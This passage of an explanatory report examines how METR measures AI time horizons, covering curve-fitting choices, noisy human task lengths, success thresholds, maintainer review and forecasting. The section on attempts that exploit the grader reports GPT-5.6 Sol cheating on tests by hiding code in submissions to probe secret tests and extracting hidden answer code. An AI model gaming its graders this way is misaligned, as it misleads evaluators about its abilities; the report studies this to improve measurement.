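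To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the remaining tasks, and checked how well it predicted results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. Each model's results contain so little information about its own slope that estimating it separately adds more noise than accuracy. With a shared slope, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is about 8 hours 20 minutes. This is the best-supported way to analyse the existing suite, but the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the test could not show whether the curve is right beyond that length.

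The choice of tasks made an even larger difference. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks, so a developer could in principle train on the public tasks. Using only the private tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but lowered it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Four RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of this drop. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at them between 0% and 50% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% of the time on one and always on the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6 also did very well on other tasks that involve optimising code, so its high scores are probably genuine. The lower figure is still useful because it shows what METR would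 have published if its suite had happened to include fewer tasks of this kind.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Forecast later by, at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12 hours | |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes count as successes | 9 hours | 2 months |
| Same slope for all models | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 3 months |
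| Private tasks only, same slope for all models | 5 hours 45 minutes | 4 months |

All of these figures are within METR's interval. Noise in the task lengths, which Barry considered the least certain part of the analysis, could lower them further.

The revisions mainly affect the newest model, so they also change how fast progress appears to be. Lee notes that METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. That looks like a doubling time of two months. If only the private tasks are counted and GPT-5.2's horizon stays near six hours, the increase shrinks to about 20%, and a doubling would take almost eight months. Two models are too few to fit a trend, but many readers took the jump as a sign that progress had sped up. Lee concluded that the acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

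### What a doubling means

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the logarithm in METR's formula with a function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI:

p = σ(β(f(h) − f(t)))

Here p is again the probability of success, h the model's horizon and t the length of the task. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, fitted to the data. It can rise quickly or slowly as tasks get longer, but cannot fall. All AI models share the same f and the same β.

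A second version of their model uses item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing for estimating test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. It gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It also accounts for how little information repeated attempts add. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas a shared-slope curve with independent attempts predicts about 60%.

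Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on task families they had left out of the fit. Both did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared-slope curve did better than METR's original method on 11. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly coincide with the shared-slope curve, so the new method does little to settle the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

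The new formula changes what a doubling of the horizon means. In METR's formula, doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success on every task by the same factor, 2^β. In the new formula, the improvement depends on how much f rises between the old horizon and the new one. For easy tasks, those that take two to 30 minutes, f is almost flat, so a model's horizon can double nearly four times across that range while its chances on any given task barely improve. A forecaster who assumes a seven-month doubling time would count those doublings as 27 months of progress.

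This affects METR's published trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities, rescaled to minutes, instead of their horizons, and the result matched METR's figures almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's method fits a straight line across the whole range of difficulty, which smooths over the flat stretch. Its figures for models in that stretch are therefore unreliable as task lengths but still useful as a measure of ability, and the slope of the long-run trend is probably about right.

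Forecasters face a harder problem with the longest tasks, because nobody knows the shape of f beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could become unusually flat or steep there. Going from 30 hours to a work-month takes 2.5 doublings, or ten months at a four-month doubling time. If f is flat over that range, AI will reach a work-month almost immediately and the forecast will be up to ten months too late. If f is twice as steep as it was below 30 hours, the forecast will be ten months too early.

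Cotra gives a reason to expect a flatter curve. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several workers because each step depends on the last, but people can usually split a month-long project into parts. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough that workers need no wider understanding of it might itself take two months.

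### Claude Mythos Preview and the missing upper bound

Barry's alternatives mostly lower the newest models' time horizons, which makes forecasts later. The lack of harder tasks can make forecasts too late, as can happen with benchmarks where scores are near the maximum. A model that can do any 30-hour task and a model that can do a year's work would both solve the entire suite, so METR could not tell them apart.

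METR came close to this point with its next record. The Decoder reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR called this result "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". When it added the model to its chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's interval lies entirely inside that of Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing the two models task by task would be more informative than comparing their intervals, but the suite could not measure the size of the improvement.

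The chart then received no new models until November, when Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. By October, the latest measurement was seven months old. A forecaster could still extend the trend, which at a four-month doubling time gives about 54 hours for October. The missing measurements would have done no harm if the trend had continued, but if progress had sped up, the forecaster would have had no data to show it and the forecast would have been late.

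By March, Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 already looked too low, and Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December would require a doubling time of a little over three months. Cotra also doubted that METR could create enough similar new tasks to measure horizons that long.

Based on the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a forecast that started from a 12-hour horizon could be up to ten months late but only about five months early. The better-supported statistical methods gave horizons below 12 hours, however, so this asymmetry does not make a late forecast more likely.

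Some evidence from outside the suite suggests that it missed part of what models could do. Cotra points to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large computer game to a new format, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a 12-hour horizon would suggest. These projects had unusually precise specifications, and Cotra thought that AI already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such work. The examples therefore show that 12 hours was too low for very precisely specified programming, but not whether it was too low for METR's tasks, which are less precisely specified.

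When models solve the hardest tasks, forecasters also lose evidence of what AI cannot yet do, and so of how far away a milestone still is. A nearly completed suite puts only a lower bound on a model's ability. Harder tasks would restore the upper bound, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt one. Models also continue to improve while evaluators develop the tasks.

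METR has partly replaced its suite with other evidence. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran few tests itself. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

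That last judgement is an upper bound, but it is much vaguer than a list of failed tasks, and a forecaster can't plot "a substantial step" on a trend line. It also depends partly on what Anthropic chose to share, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text.

### Grading work that no human can do

One main reason for METR's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 was the model's performance on a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Scores on a task like this can keep improving until they reach the limits of the hardware. The grader only has to check the trained model and measure what the training took, so it can record a result no human has achieved.

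Mathematics offers an even clearer case. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, each step of a proof is written so that a computer program can check it against the rules of logic. The program can do this without being able to find the proof, just as anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. Evaluators can therefore use problems that no human has solved, so they will not run out of hard tasks when AI overtakes the best mathematicians. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant.

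METR's tasks have automatic graders too, but METR also needs to know how long each task takes a person. This requirement limits the length of its tasks and rules out anything people cannot do. An open problem in mathematics has no human completion time. If an AI solves one, it has done something no mathematician had managed, but forecasters have no number of hours to put on the chart. They learn that the time-horizon scale has become too short, but not by how many doublings.

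Superhuman work is harder to recognise when the grader is a person. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. They could recognise poor designs, but it is less clear that they could tell a good design from one far better than any they would have thought of.

Developers also use automatic checks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This training is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. AI may therefore become superhuman at proving theorems well before it is superhuman at planning research. A forecaster who treats solved open problems as a measure of both skills would predict automated AI research too early.

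## Missing and estimated human completion times

METR needs to know how long each task in its suite takes a human, and the most reliable way to find out is to pay skilled people to do the task and time them. Two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The successful attempts alone would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. The million-dollar estimate, which comes to over $300 an hour, is presumably higher because people who can do such work charge more and because METR would also have to pay for failed attempts.

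In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR says it did the least work it could to establish a robust trend because building tasks and timing people were both so expensive. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the task suite used for the Claude Opus 4.6 estimates. It dropped some flawed tasks and added longer ones. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. (Cotra's count of 19 is lower, perhaps because it leaves out tasks rated at exactly eight hours.) METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

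Estimated completion times are much less common among the shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task and used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66. If 26 of those are long tasks, METR estimated the times for 84% of the long tasks and only 20% of the rest. The newest models solve most of the short tasks, so their time horizons depend heavily on the long ones. Cotra gives this as one reason the latest horizons are much noisier than those of 2025.

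A task's price may be a poor substitute for measuring how long people take to complete it. METR's note mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between price and how often a model succeeded on tasks in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The note's author did not know why.

### How far off the lengths are

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task's length is four hours. METR's formula treats this length as exact, even when it is a researcher's estimate instead, so the published confidence intervals leave out any error in it.

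In his research note for METR, Barry measured this error by comparing the times of different people who had succeeded at the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with the times people later needed. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task that METR rates at 16 hours could therefore take four hours or 64.

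Barry's statistical model multiplies a task's true length by a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed around zero. The logarithm's standard deviation is 0.78 for one attempt, 0.78/√n for the geometric mean of n successful attempts, and 1.05 for an estimate.

| Basis of the task's length | 80% of lengths are within a factor of |
|---|---|
| Researcher's estimate | 3.8 |
| One successful attempt | 2.7 |
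| Two successful attempts | 2.0 |
| Four successful attempts | 1.6 |

Even a single successful attempt is better than an estimate. The figure for estimates may also be too optimistic for the longest tasks, because Barry could check estimates only for tasks that somebody had completed, and few people have completed the longest ones.

AI results offer a partial check on task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian's second model gives each task its own difficulty, so a task with a badly wrong length should look unusually easy or hard for that length. They found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, which would be unlikely if most lengths were badly wrong. But if a single task looks odd, the results cannot show whether METR misjudged its length or the work happens to suit AI.

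### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimated

Random errors largely cancel out in the middle of the suite, where about as many tasks have estimates that are too long as too short, but they don't cancel out among the longest tasks. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks that really take four hours and ten that really take 16, and researchers estimate a tenth of each group at four times the true length, a tenth at a quarter of it, and the rest correctly. Eleven tasks then have an estimate of 16 hours, but three of them really take four. The suite has no 64-hour tasks that researchers could have mistaken for 16-hour ones, so no underestimates offset these three overestimates. The true lengths of the 11 tasks have a geometric mean of about 11 hours, and the only task with an estimate of 64 hours really takes 16.

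A strong model will solve most of the four-hour tasks, including the three that METR would count as 16-hour successes. Those three successes make the fitted curve flatter and push its 50% point towards longer tasks. The noise has the opposite effect on the 80% horizon, because failures on 16-hour tasks estimated at four hours are counted at a length where the model should usually succeed. Noisy lengths therefore tend to make forecasts too early if they use the newest models' 50% horizons, and too late if they use 80% horizons.

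Barry could not remove the noise from the data, so he used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which starts by adding more. He multiplied the task lengths by random factors, chosen so that the added noise had λ times the variance of the noise already present. He made 200 such datasets for each value of λ, estimated the horizons from each one, and fitted a curve to the results:

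h(λ) = h(0) × e^(cλ)

Here h(0) is the horizon from the original data, and c describes how quickly added noise raises it. Setting λ to 1 doubles the noise variance. Setting it to −1 corresponds to removing all the noise, so the corrected horizon is h(0) × e^(−c).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a drop of 36%. On the fitted curve, doubling the variance would instead have raised it to about 19 hours. Barry concluded that noise in the lengths could be inflating METR's estimate, and that correcting for it could lower the estimate by 25 to 40%. At a four-month doubling time, that would delay a forecast by two to three months.

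He also tried a simpler correction, which counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. He was confident that several tasks really do take at least that long. This cap lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, which suggests that the long horizons are not due to a few grossly overestimated tasks. The cap does not correct overestimates below eight hours, such as an estimate of six hours for a two-hour task, and it shortens tasks that really do take longer than eight.

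| Correction for noise in the lengths | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Forecast later by, at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | |
| Eight-hour cap | 10 to 11 hours | under 1 month |
| SIMEX | 7 hours 38 minutes | 3 months |
| SIMEX, same slope for all models | 7 hours 51 minutes | 2 months |
| SIMEX, private tasks only | 5 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |

The correction for noise partly overlaps with the changes to the curve that Barry tested. Using the same slope for every model had already lowered the horizon to 8 hours 20 minutes, and SIMEX lowered it by only another 6%. A forecaster who subtracted 36% from that lower figure would correct much of the same error twice.

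An obvious weakness of SIMEX is that it extrapolates to a noise level for which there are no data. The simulations also varied widely. When Barry doubled the variance, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from zero to 150%. He could not rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and 60%, or between zero and five months. For 80% horizons, he roughly guessed an increase of 20%, which would bring a forecast forward by one month.

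### Failed attempts and averages

Other choices make METR's task lengths too short. METR discards failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. But working on a task for 16 hours without finishing is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Suppose two people complete a task in two and eight hours, and a third gives up after 16. METR would set the task's length at four hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If the third person would have needed at least 16 hours, the geometric mean of all three times would be at least 6.3 hours.

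Survival analysis can include the incomplete times from failed attempts, just as medical researchers use it to include patients who leave a trial before it ends. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these attempts, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. If horizons double every four months, this brings a forecast forward by about one and a half to two months.

That would offset most of the SIMEX correction. If both corrections applied in full to Claude Opus 4.6, its horizon would be about 10 to 11 hours, and the forecast would be at most a month later than one based on the published 12 hours. Nobody has tested the two corrections together, and the size of the second depends on why people failed. Survival analysis usually assumes that people who stop would have needed about as long as those still working at that point. The correction is too small if people stop because they see that they are nowhere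 near a solution, and too large if they stop because they are bored or have misread the instructions.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* puts much more weight on the failures. It fits a success curve to METR's human baseliners as well as to the AI models, and finds the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than the baseliners. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Extending the faster trend suggests AI will reach human-level horizons in about 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

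Much of the difference comes from how two falling curves cross. Suppose all AI models share the slope β and people have a shallower slope b. Each time a model's 50% horizon doubles, the crossing point is multiplied by

2^(β/(β − b))

If b is half of β, the crossing point quadruples each time the horizon doubles, so the crossing point doubles every 3.4 months. A doubling time of 1.9 months requires b to be about 72% of β. The doubling time is therefore very sensitive to how quickly people's success rate falls on longer tasks. If people fail long tasks partly because they lose interest, the human curve is too steep and the forecast is too early.

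Task lengths also depend on the choice of average. For the task that took one person two hours and another eight, the arithmetic mean is five hours, 25% more than METR's geometric mean of four. METR's note reports a difference of about 25% for its tasks in general, and Barry's noise model predicts 26% for tasks with four successful attempts. If all lengths rose by a quarter, forecasts would move just over a month earlier. The effect on recent models should be smaller, since most of the long tasks have estimated times, to which neither average applies.

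Both averages are valid. The geometric mean is close to the time a typical person needs, while the arithmetic mean is better for estimating what an employer would pay for many such tasks, because a few very slow attempts add a lot to the total cost. A forecaster predicting when AI will be able to replace a month of paid labour should arguably use the arithmetic mean.

Task lengths also depend on whom METR hires. These people are skilled professionals, but METR says in its note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If those engineers needed half as long, a model with a 12-hour horizon by METR's measure would have a six-hour horizon by theirs. A forecast of when AI will replace top engineers would then be four months too early, though a forecast about ordinary programmers wouldn't need this correction.

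### Effects on the measured acceleration

When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the confidence intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's interval covers about 15 months of possible forecast dates, so widening it by 14% would add roughly two months.

The slope could still be wrong if METR's errors depend on a task's length. Stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks, which would hide some of the recent progress. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

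Tom Cunningham raised the possibility that the estimated lengths of the untimed long tasks are systematically wrong. If researchers overestimated these lengths, some of the acceleration measured in 2025 did not happen, whereas if they underestimated them, progress accelerated by more than the chart shows.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives a doubling time of about four months on the Time Horizon 1.1 data. At that rate, horizons doubled six times in the two years before Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows what happens if the lengths of the short tasks are right and only the new model's 12-hour horizon is wrong.

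| Error in the 12-hour horizon | Corrected doubling time | Wait from Claude Opus 4.6 to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 15 months |
| 57% too long, as SIMEX suggests | 4.5 months | 20 months |
| Twice too long | 4.8 months | 23 months |
| Half as long as it should be | 3.4 months | 10 months |

The SIMEX correction now delays the forecast by five months instead of three, because it changes the slope as well as the starting point. Barry's results support treating it this way, because noise in the lengths had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. A trend fitted to many models would change less than these figures, which use only the first and last points.

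Overestimated task lengths seem much more likely to have exaggerated the acceleration than to have created it. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have doubled only 3.4 times in those two years. For METR to measure six doublings instead, it would have to have overstated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about six. Estimates for single tasks are sometimes that far off, but here the estimates for most of the long tasks would have to be too high.

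The five long tasks with measured times are too few to determine how large the exaggeration is. If METR had both an estimate and one successful attempt for each task, then with the noise Barry found, the average difference between the two would have a 95% margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction, so a twofold bias in the estimates could easily go unnoticed.

Even without such a bias, forecasts based on METR's results would depend heavily on the choice of growth curve. The analysis that gives the four-month doubling time fitted four reasonable curves to these results, and they fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

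### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

METR's next suite also depends on estimates. According to Newsroom America, the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 are estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. The time-horizon chart still measures difficulty by human working time, so the estimate determines where a model is placed on the chart when it succeeds at an untimed task.

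In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that the leading models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Going from a 40-hour horizon to a one-month horizon of 167 hours takes 2.1 doublings. That is seven and a half months at the new doubling time of 3.6 months and just over eight months at the earlier 4.0, a difference of less than a month. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 20 months instead of 23. The drop from 4.0 to 3.6 months is about 10%, roughly the most that the doubling time moved when ErnestScribbler changed the treatment of human times, so it is weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

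An error in the estimated lengths matters more. If the tasks that METR rates at a week actually take 20 hours, the one-month horizon is one doubling further away, and the wait grows from 7.5 months to 11. If they take ten hours, the wait grows to nearly 15 months. Both figures assume a doubling time of 3.6 months. If METR had overestimated the lengths of only the new tasks, the true doubling time would be longer and the delay greater.

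The time needed to measure how long people take on frontier tasks also grows as fast as horizons do. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the human time needed for each such task increases tenfold in a year. Two baselines for each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's work.

METR could detect a systematic error without timing every task, however. If one person successfully completed each of 20 week-long tasks, the work would take about 800 hours and cost about $40,000 at METR's minimum rate, plus the cost of failed attempts. With the noise that Barry measured, comparing those times with the estimates would determine the average bias to within a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. At the current doubling time, that factor corresponds to a three-month uncertainty in the forecast date.

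## What counts as success on a task

A time horizon depends on how often a model has to succeed and on what counts as a success. METR's headline figures use a 50% success rate, and a program usually checks whether an attempt passes. A forecaster could instead require a success rate of 80% or 99%. An evaluator could ask experienced programmers to judge the work, and they would reject many attempts that pass the program's tests.

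### The success threshold

In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the slope β is large, a model goes from usually succeeding to usually failing within a narrow range of task lengths, so its 50% and 80% horizons are close together. The table shows the effect of β for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

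| Slope β | 80% horizon | Forecast later by if it requires 80%, at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 minutes | 16 months |
| 0.86 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 9 months |
| 1 | 3 hours | 8 months |
| 2 | 6 hours | 4 months |

With a slope of β, the 80% horizon is 2/β doublings behind the 50% horizon. If the horizons double every D months, the 80% horizon therefore reaches a given task length 2D/β months after the 50% horizon does. A slope of 0.86 corresponds to the factor of five that Kwa and colleagues found between the two horizons.

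If β is the same for every model, the choice of threshold changes the level of the trend but not its doubling time. METR describes the two trends as very similar.

A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, thought that the 50% and 80% horizons had recently stopped moving together. The published figures give that impression. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, the figures in Barry's note for METR imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of about ten. The 50% horizon had risen more than fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold, although METR had also changed its task suite in between.

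Most of this divergence probably comes from the slope that METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6. If all models are given the same slope, which was the approach that best predicted results on unseen tasks, Opus 4.6's horizons are 8 hours 20 minutes and about 1 hour 36 minutes. Their ratio is then 5.2, close to GPT-5's.

METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two fitted numbers, so they are not independent measurements. METR's note on the limits of time horizons points out that a model's 80% horizon can even get shorter when the model improves at tasks it usually fails. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. A new version solves 50% of the 16-hour tasks and does as well as before on the others. If there are equal numbers of tasks of each length, the best-fitting curve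 becomes flatter. The 50% horizon rises to about ten hours, but the 80% horizon falls to 31 minutes.

Noisy task lengths and unexpected failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, because both add failures at lengths where the model should nearly always succeed. Barry found that other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. An increase of 100% is one doubling, so it would bring a forecast forward by four months if horizons double every four months.

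This matters when people use 80% horizons to test a forecast. In August 2025, the forum user tdko compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with a faster-than-exponential curve from *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of that year. tdko doubted that any model released in 2025 would come close. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. This rose to a little more than two hours when Barry counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The curve was too steep on either figure, but the flattened fit makes the miss look nearly twice as large.

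### Why nobody reports a 99% horizon

METR says in its note that some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly and hard to detect. With a slope of 0.86, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about eight minutes at 98% and about three and a half minutes at 99%. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster who requires 99% success would expect AI to reach any given horizon 31 months later than one who accepts 50%.

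These figures extend the curve into a range where METR has too little data to check it. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, more than the 228 in its entire suite. Even 300 independent tasks would barely be enough, because a model that passes all of them could still have a true failure rate of about 1%.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost perfect graders. Suppose 2% of the tasks at every length have a broken test that no answer can pass. Even a perfect model would then score only 98%. No model would succeed 99% of the time at any length, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero. A forecaster waiting for a 99% horizon of one hour would never see it, however capable AI became.

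The same label noise causes much smaller errors at lower thresholds. With a slope of 0.86, horizons taken directly from the observed success rates would be 5% too short at 50%, 12% at 80% and 45% at 95%. If horizons double every four months, these errors would make a forecast late by about a week, three weeks and three and a half months, respectively.

METR expects the true horizons at higher reliability to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% and 80% horizons. This is a reasonable guess if β is stable, but no one has measured it.

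### Passing the tests and passing review

Automatic tests usually check whether a program works. A software project also needs code that other people can read, document and maintain. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the human developer's tests. It passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks, after discarding runs in which the model had found the human solution online. They judged none of the 15 attempts ready to add to the project.

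Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The model had therefore done useful work that would score zero in a pass-or-fail human review.

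Four attempts is a very small sample. Even if reviewers accepted half of the code that passed the tests, they would reject all four about 6% of the time. The projects also had unusually strict standards, and METR used a simple agent that it had not tuned much for this work.

A larger comparison by METR (2026) did find an acceptance rate of about half. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for this strictness. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still 24 percentage points below their scores from automatic tests.

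METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automatic tests gave a horizon six or seven times as long as the one based on whether maintainers would accept the code. If the horizon doubles every four months, a forecaster who wants code that maintainers would accept should therefore add about 11 months to a forecast based on tests.

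The delay would be much longer if the maintainers' trend were also slower. The horizons of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months apart, imply a doubling time of 4.1 months if success is judged by the tests and 7.5 months if it is judged by the maintainers. Starting from a horizon of 8 minutes, AI would reach a one-month horizon after 42 months at the faster rate and 77 months at the slower one. But METR warns against drawing conclusions about the trend from these data. Its 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months in one direction to two months in the other, and the gap in yearly improvement shrank when METR looked only at models that were the best of their time.

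Neither comparison shows that the models are unable to write acceptable code. They had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the complaints about style and documentation. If developers train models with AI graders that judge these qualities well, the gap could close quickly. The date in a forecast that simply adds 11 months would then be too late.

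Automatic tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified. When METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, they found wrongly rejected work on only one of 27 problems. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding, because a test can be unfair even when the code it rejects also has real bugs, and METR did not choose the 31 changes at random.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's headline result should have been the one for the messier half of its original tasks, where no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. He notes that METR itself lists automatic scoring among the ways its tasks differ from real work, because automatic scoring restricts the form of an answer and leaves less room for judgement. This is a good reason to doubt the level of METR's trend, but a weaker reason to doubt its slope, since success rates rose by similar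 amounts on messier and tidier tasks.

In METR's November 2026 update, models also had to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people.

### Attempts that exploit the grader

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts. Several people then review these, and METR normally scores confirmed cheating as failure.

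The choice of what counts as success determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

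| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | One-month horizon, at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | October 2027 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | November 2026 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | already reached |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as successes overstates what it can do, because it didn't solve the tasks. Counting them as failures may understate it, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model's horizon. If models cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve, leaving these attempts out also removes failures and makes the estimated horizon too long.

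METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That may well be the best available judgement, but because it relies partly on the trend, a forecaster can't use it as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

Cheating can also distort the slope of the trend. If each new model cheats more often, METR's usual rule understates the models' abilities by a growing amount, and forecasts predict milestones too late. Cheating that METR fails to detect counts as success and makes the predicted dates too early. METR says the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different horizons for the same model even if they use the same rule.

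### Workers' ratings of everyday tasks

Few tasks outside software and mathematics have tests that a program can run. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked workers to grade AI on tasks from their own occupations, drawn from a US Department of Labor database. GPT-4 selected the 63% of tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned each into a concrete example of about 150 words with all the necessary information.

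The study covers 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models wrote answers of up to 700 words. For each example, one worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long the task would take a person and rated five answers from 1 to 9. The workers were not told that AI had written the answers, and they gave 60,845 ratings in total.

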